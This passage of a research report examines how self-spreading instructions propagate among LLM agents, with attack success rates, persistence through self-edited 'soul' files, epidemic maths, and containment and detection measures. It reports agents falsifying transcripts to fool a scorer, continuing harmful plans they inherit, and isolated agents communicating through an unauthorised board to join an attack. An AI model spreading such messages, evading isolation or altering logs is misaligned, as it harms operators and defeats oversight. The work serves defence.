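| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 24% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 44% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 76% |

The researchers tuned the attack to each model separately. GPT-5.6 Luna required 4,002 development runs. They stopped work on Grok 4.6 after 571 runs because of the cost, when about a fifth of the attacks were reaching a second assistant. A resistant model therefore makes an attack more expensive, but these results can't show whether it can prevent one. This version of the attack needed access to an outside server, so a company could block it by letting its assistants contact only approved servers.

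### How an idea survives a restart

An agent loses its conversation when a session ends, so an idea carries over to the next session only if it is in a file. The agents in the chain experiment had a memory file and, as in OpenClaw, a "soul" file that describes the agent's character and goals. The agent can edit its soul file, which the software inserts into the system prompt at the start of every session.

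Of the agents infected by the action messages, 88% had the message in their soul file and 12% only in other files. The choice of file strongly affected what happened at the next meeting:

| Where the agent kept the message | New agent infected | Infected agent failed to pass it on | New agent did not accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soul file | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Other files | 17% | 68% | 14% |

Most of the difference arose before the new agent had any decision to make. An agent with the message in an ordinary file often overlooked it or ignored it after restarting. Leaving out the meetings in which the infected agent failed to pass the message on gives a smaller gap:

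soul file: 55 / (100 − 23) ≈ 71%

other files: 17 / (100 − 68) ≈ 53%

Stopping agents from editing their own soul files would therefore probably slow the spread a good deal, even if new agents were still as easy to persuade.

Ideas also changed as agents retold them. In one chain, a message about the importance of American technology gradually became one about the type of computer the agents were running on. It kept spreading after it lost its political content, so an investigator searching for the original claim would have missed the later cases. Messages that agents copied word for word changed much less. But when the team ran the action messages through 20 meetings in a row, some altered versions of two of them spread better than the originals.

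### How far a warning helped

Of the defences that Papadopoulos and colleagues tested, the easiest to add was a short paragraph in the soul file. It told agents that some ideas try to spread themselves, and that they should refuse any request to both do something and pass the request on. With this warning in place, the action messages stopped spreading. Some of the warned agents persuaded the infected agent to remove the message from its files.

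The team then tried to develop messages that would get past the warning. After 15 rounds and more than 150 attempts on Claude Haiku 4.5, no message had spread beyond one new agent, and most had failed to persuade even that one. This is strong evidence that the warning works against the kind of message the team could produce. However, all of their successful messages openly asked agents to pass them on, which is what the warning describes. The team tested only one model and can't rule out a message that persuades an agent to ignore the warning.

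Influence can also spread without such a request. Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Thought Virus*, gave one agent a prompt containing text unrelated in meaning to the concept they wanted to promote. The resulting bias spread through a network of six agents, weakening along the way but not disappearing. This resembles subliminal learning, but it happens through prompts rather than training. A warning about suspicious requests does little to help an agent recognise such messages.

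An agent may also continue another agent's unsafe work, even if it rarely starts such work itself. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in 20 scenarios where they took over a task from a record of earlier steps. The agents carried out harmful actions 0–5% of the time on normal tasks, but 40–95% of the time when the record showed a harmful plan already under way. The second rate was 5 to 45 percentage points higher than when the researchers asked for the same harm directly. The experiment covered only one handover, so it doesn't show whether the plan would have spread further.

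The action messages spread less when agents had other work to do, mostly because the work distracted infected agents from mentioning the messages. Telling agents that they were on a social network also reduced the spread, because it made them trust strangers less.

### When spread dies out

Whether an idea keeps spreading depends on how many others each infected agent infects on average, which epidemiologists call the reproduction number. Suppose that an agent contacts 10 others and that each adopts the idea with a probability of either 0.08 or 0.12. These numbers are illustrative, not measurements:

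10 × 0.08 = 0.8

10 × 0.12 = 1.2

At 0.8, each round of infections is smaller than the last, and the expected total, including the first agent, is

1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5

The outbreak therefore ends after about five cases on average. At 1.2, the rounds grow on average, but an outbreak can still end early if the first few agents happen to infect nobody. It dies out only if every chain that the first agent starts also dies out. In a Poisson model, where infections happen independently at a constant average rate, the probability d of dying out satisfies

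d = e^(−1.2 × (1 − d))

The solution below 1 is d ≈ 0.69, which leaves a 31% chance of a large outbreak. In this example, raising the adoption rate by only four percentage points allows some outbreaks to take over the network, when previously they all died out.

By the same reasoning, if each contact succeeds with probability p, an agent must meet more than 1/p others for the idea to keep spreading. For the action messages, the average success rate was about 50% after the first meeting (0.88 × 55% + 0.12 × 17%), so roughly two contacts would be enough. If agents could save messages only in ordinary files, the success rate would be 17%, and they would need about six contacts. Real networks would probably require more contacts in both cases, because most of the agents in the chain had nothing else to do and met only one other agent at a time.

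Real agents also break the assumptions behind these calculations, including the assumption that they all spread an idea equally. *Share-Borne AI Virus* reports that in larger simulations with 30 assistants, those infected early infected 1.3 to 2.1 others on average. Yet 53% of all infected assistants infected nobody, while the most active 20% caused 69% of the infections. Timing explains some of this, since an assistant infected near the end has few chances to infect others.

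Large outbreaks are less likely when some agents spread an idea more than others, even if the average stays the same. If half of the agents in the earlier example never passed the idea on and the other half passed it to 2.4 others on average, the overall average would still be 1.2. But the chance of a large outbreak from a randomly chosen first agent would fall from 31% to about 16%, because half the time the first agent would pass it to nobody.

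Copies of the same model tend to react alike, so a message that persuades one of them may persuade most of the others. Spread slows as agents run out of others to infect. In the 30-assistant simulations, the reproduction number fell below 1 as fewer uninfected assistants remained. A saved file can keep infecting readers long after it was written. One document in a DeepSeek-V4-Pro simulation infected new readers over 41 time steps and led, directly or indirectly, to 22 of the 30 infections.

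The best evidence from a real network suggests that such ideas have died out quickly so far. Papadopoulos and colleagues searched 1.4 million posts made up to March 2026 on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. After removing one large spam campaign, they found about 2,000 posts meant to start something like a mind virus. The largest apparent outbreak came mainly from synchronized posts by seven automated accounts. A few other agents copied the message, but they stopped when the seven accounts did, and the team found no sign that the copies had persuaded anyone else.

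A mock religion lasted slightly longer on Moltbook, though people who had heard of it may have kept it going. The team also built a private imitation of the site, where no message infected a second agent through posts alone. Agents there were more suspicious, and the many unrelated posts diluted the message whenever an infected agent tried to repeat it.

### Why one inspection can miss a connection

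To contain an outbreak, an operator could divide the agents into two groups and block every connection between them. This can fail if the operator works out what to block from a single inspection, because connections between agents change. Takashita (2026), in *Reachability, Not Observation*, gives a simple example with four nodes, numbered 0 to 3. Nodes 0 and 1 form one half of the network, and nodes 2 and 3 the other:

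| Step | Active links | Links between the halves |
|---|---|---|
| Even | 0–1 and 2–3 | 0 |
| Odd | 0–2 and 1–3 | 2 |

A defender who inspects the network at an even step sees no link between the halves, so they block nothing. A message that starts at node 0 can move to node 1 at that step and cross to node 3 at the next. To keep the halves apart, the defender has to block both links that appear at odd steps, even while they are inactive.

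Connections between personal assistants change in this way. Two assistants may share a document on Monday and have no contact for the rest of the week. An operator who wants to separate them needs to know all the possible connections, including those not currently in use.

Some possible connections between agents are also easy to overlook. Wu and colleagues examined public software for testing agents and found that one program ran supposedly separate agents in containers (isolated environments on one computer) that shared a network by default. The researchers were able to pass data from one container to another until they disconnected the receiving container from the network. Because they sent the data themselves, the test doesn't show that an agent would find the connection on its own.

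*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another communicated through an unauthorised message board. During an attack on Hugging Face, more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board quickly joined in. No single self-copying message caused this, but it shows how readily agents can adopt a plan from other agents outside a simulation.

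### Finding infected agents and resetting them

The obvious place to start tracing an idea is the message history, which can show which agent sent it to which. This works best when agents copy the idea word for word. If they rephrase it, an investigator has to follow the conversation from one agent to the next, and a bias like the one in *Thought Virus* may leave no recognisable trace in the messages. Agents that share only documents have no messages to examine, so the investigator needs a record of which agent read and wrote each file.

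Logs can also be wrong. Wijk and colleagues examined transcripts and found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of them, though only on a small scale. The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, but the false entries could also mislead human investigators. Investigators therefore need some records that the agents can't alter.

Saved files are usually better evidence of a lasting infection, because an idea that is not saved in a file will not survive a restart. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, a classifier checked whether each instruction in an assistant's memory seemed to come from someone other than the user. It flagged every memory infected by the main attack and wrongly flagged 4 of 24 harmless ones. The harmless examples all resembled instructions, so the error rate for ordinary notes may be lower. An attacker who knew about the classifier might write a message that looks more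 like the user's own request.

An assistant can save an attacker's goal to its files without being able to infect others. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 98% of the assistants saved the goal, but only 71% also kept enough of the instructions to pass it on. An investigator looking for the source of an outbreak would concentrate on that 71%. Cleanup would have to cover every assistant that saved the goal, since an assistant can act on a harmful goal without spreading it.

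Restarting an agent clears its conversation but leaves its files, including any message in its soul file. Even if those files are cleared too, the agent can be infected again when it opens an infected document still in circulation. In the larger document-sharing simulations, some chains of infection stopped for more than 20 time steps and then resumed from documents that were still in use.

Other agents can reinfect a clean agent in the same way. Papadopoulos and colleagues point out that once an idea has reached a sizeable share of a network, operators may have to reset most of the infected agents at once. If they reset them one at a time, those still infected can pass the idea back to the clean ones. Adding the warning during the reset could help, since a warned agent would be harder to infect again.

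For shared documents, an operator could pause sharing and check the most widely read files first, because a few files cause much of the spread. These measures would not remove copies of the agents' output that a developer has already saved as training data. Such copies may be how OpenAI's goblins reached later models.
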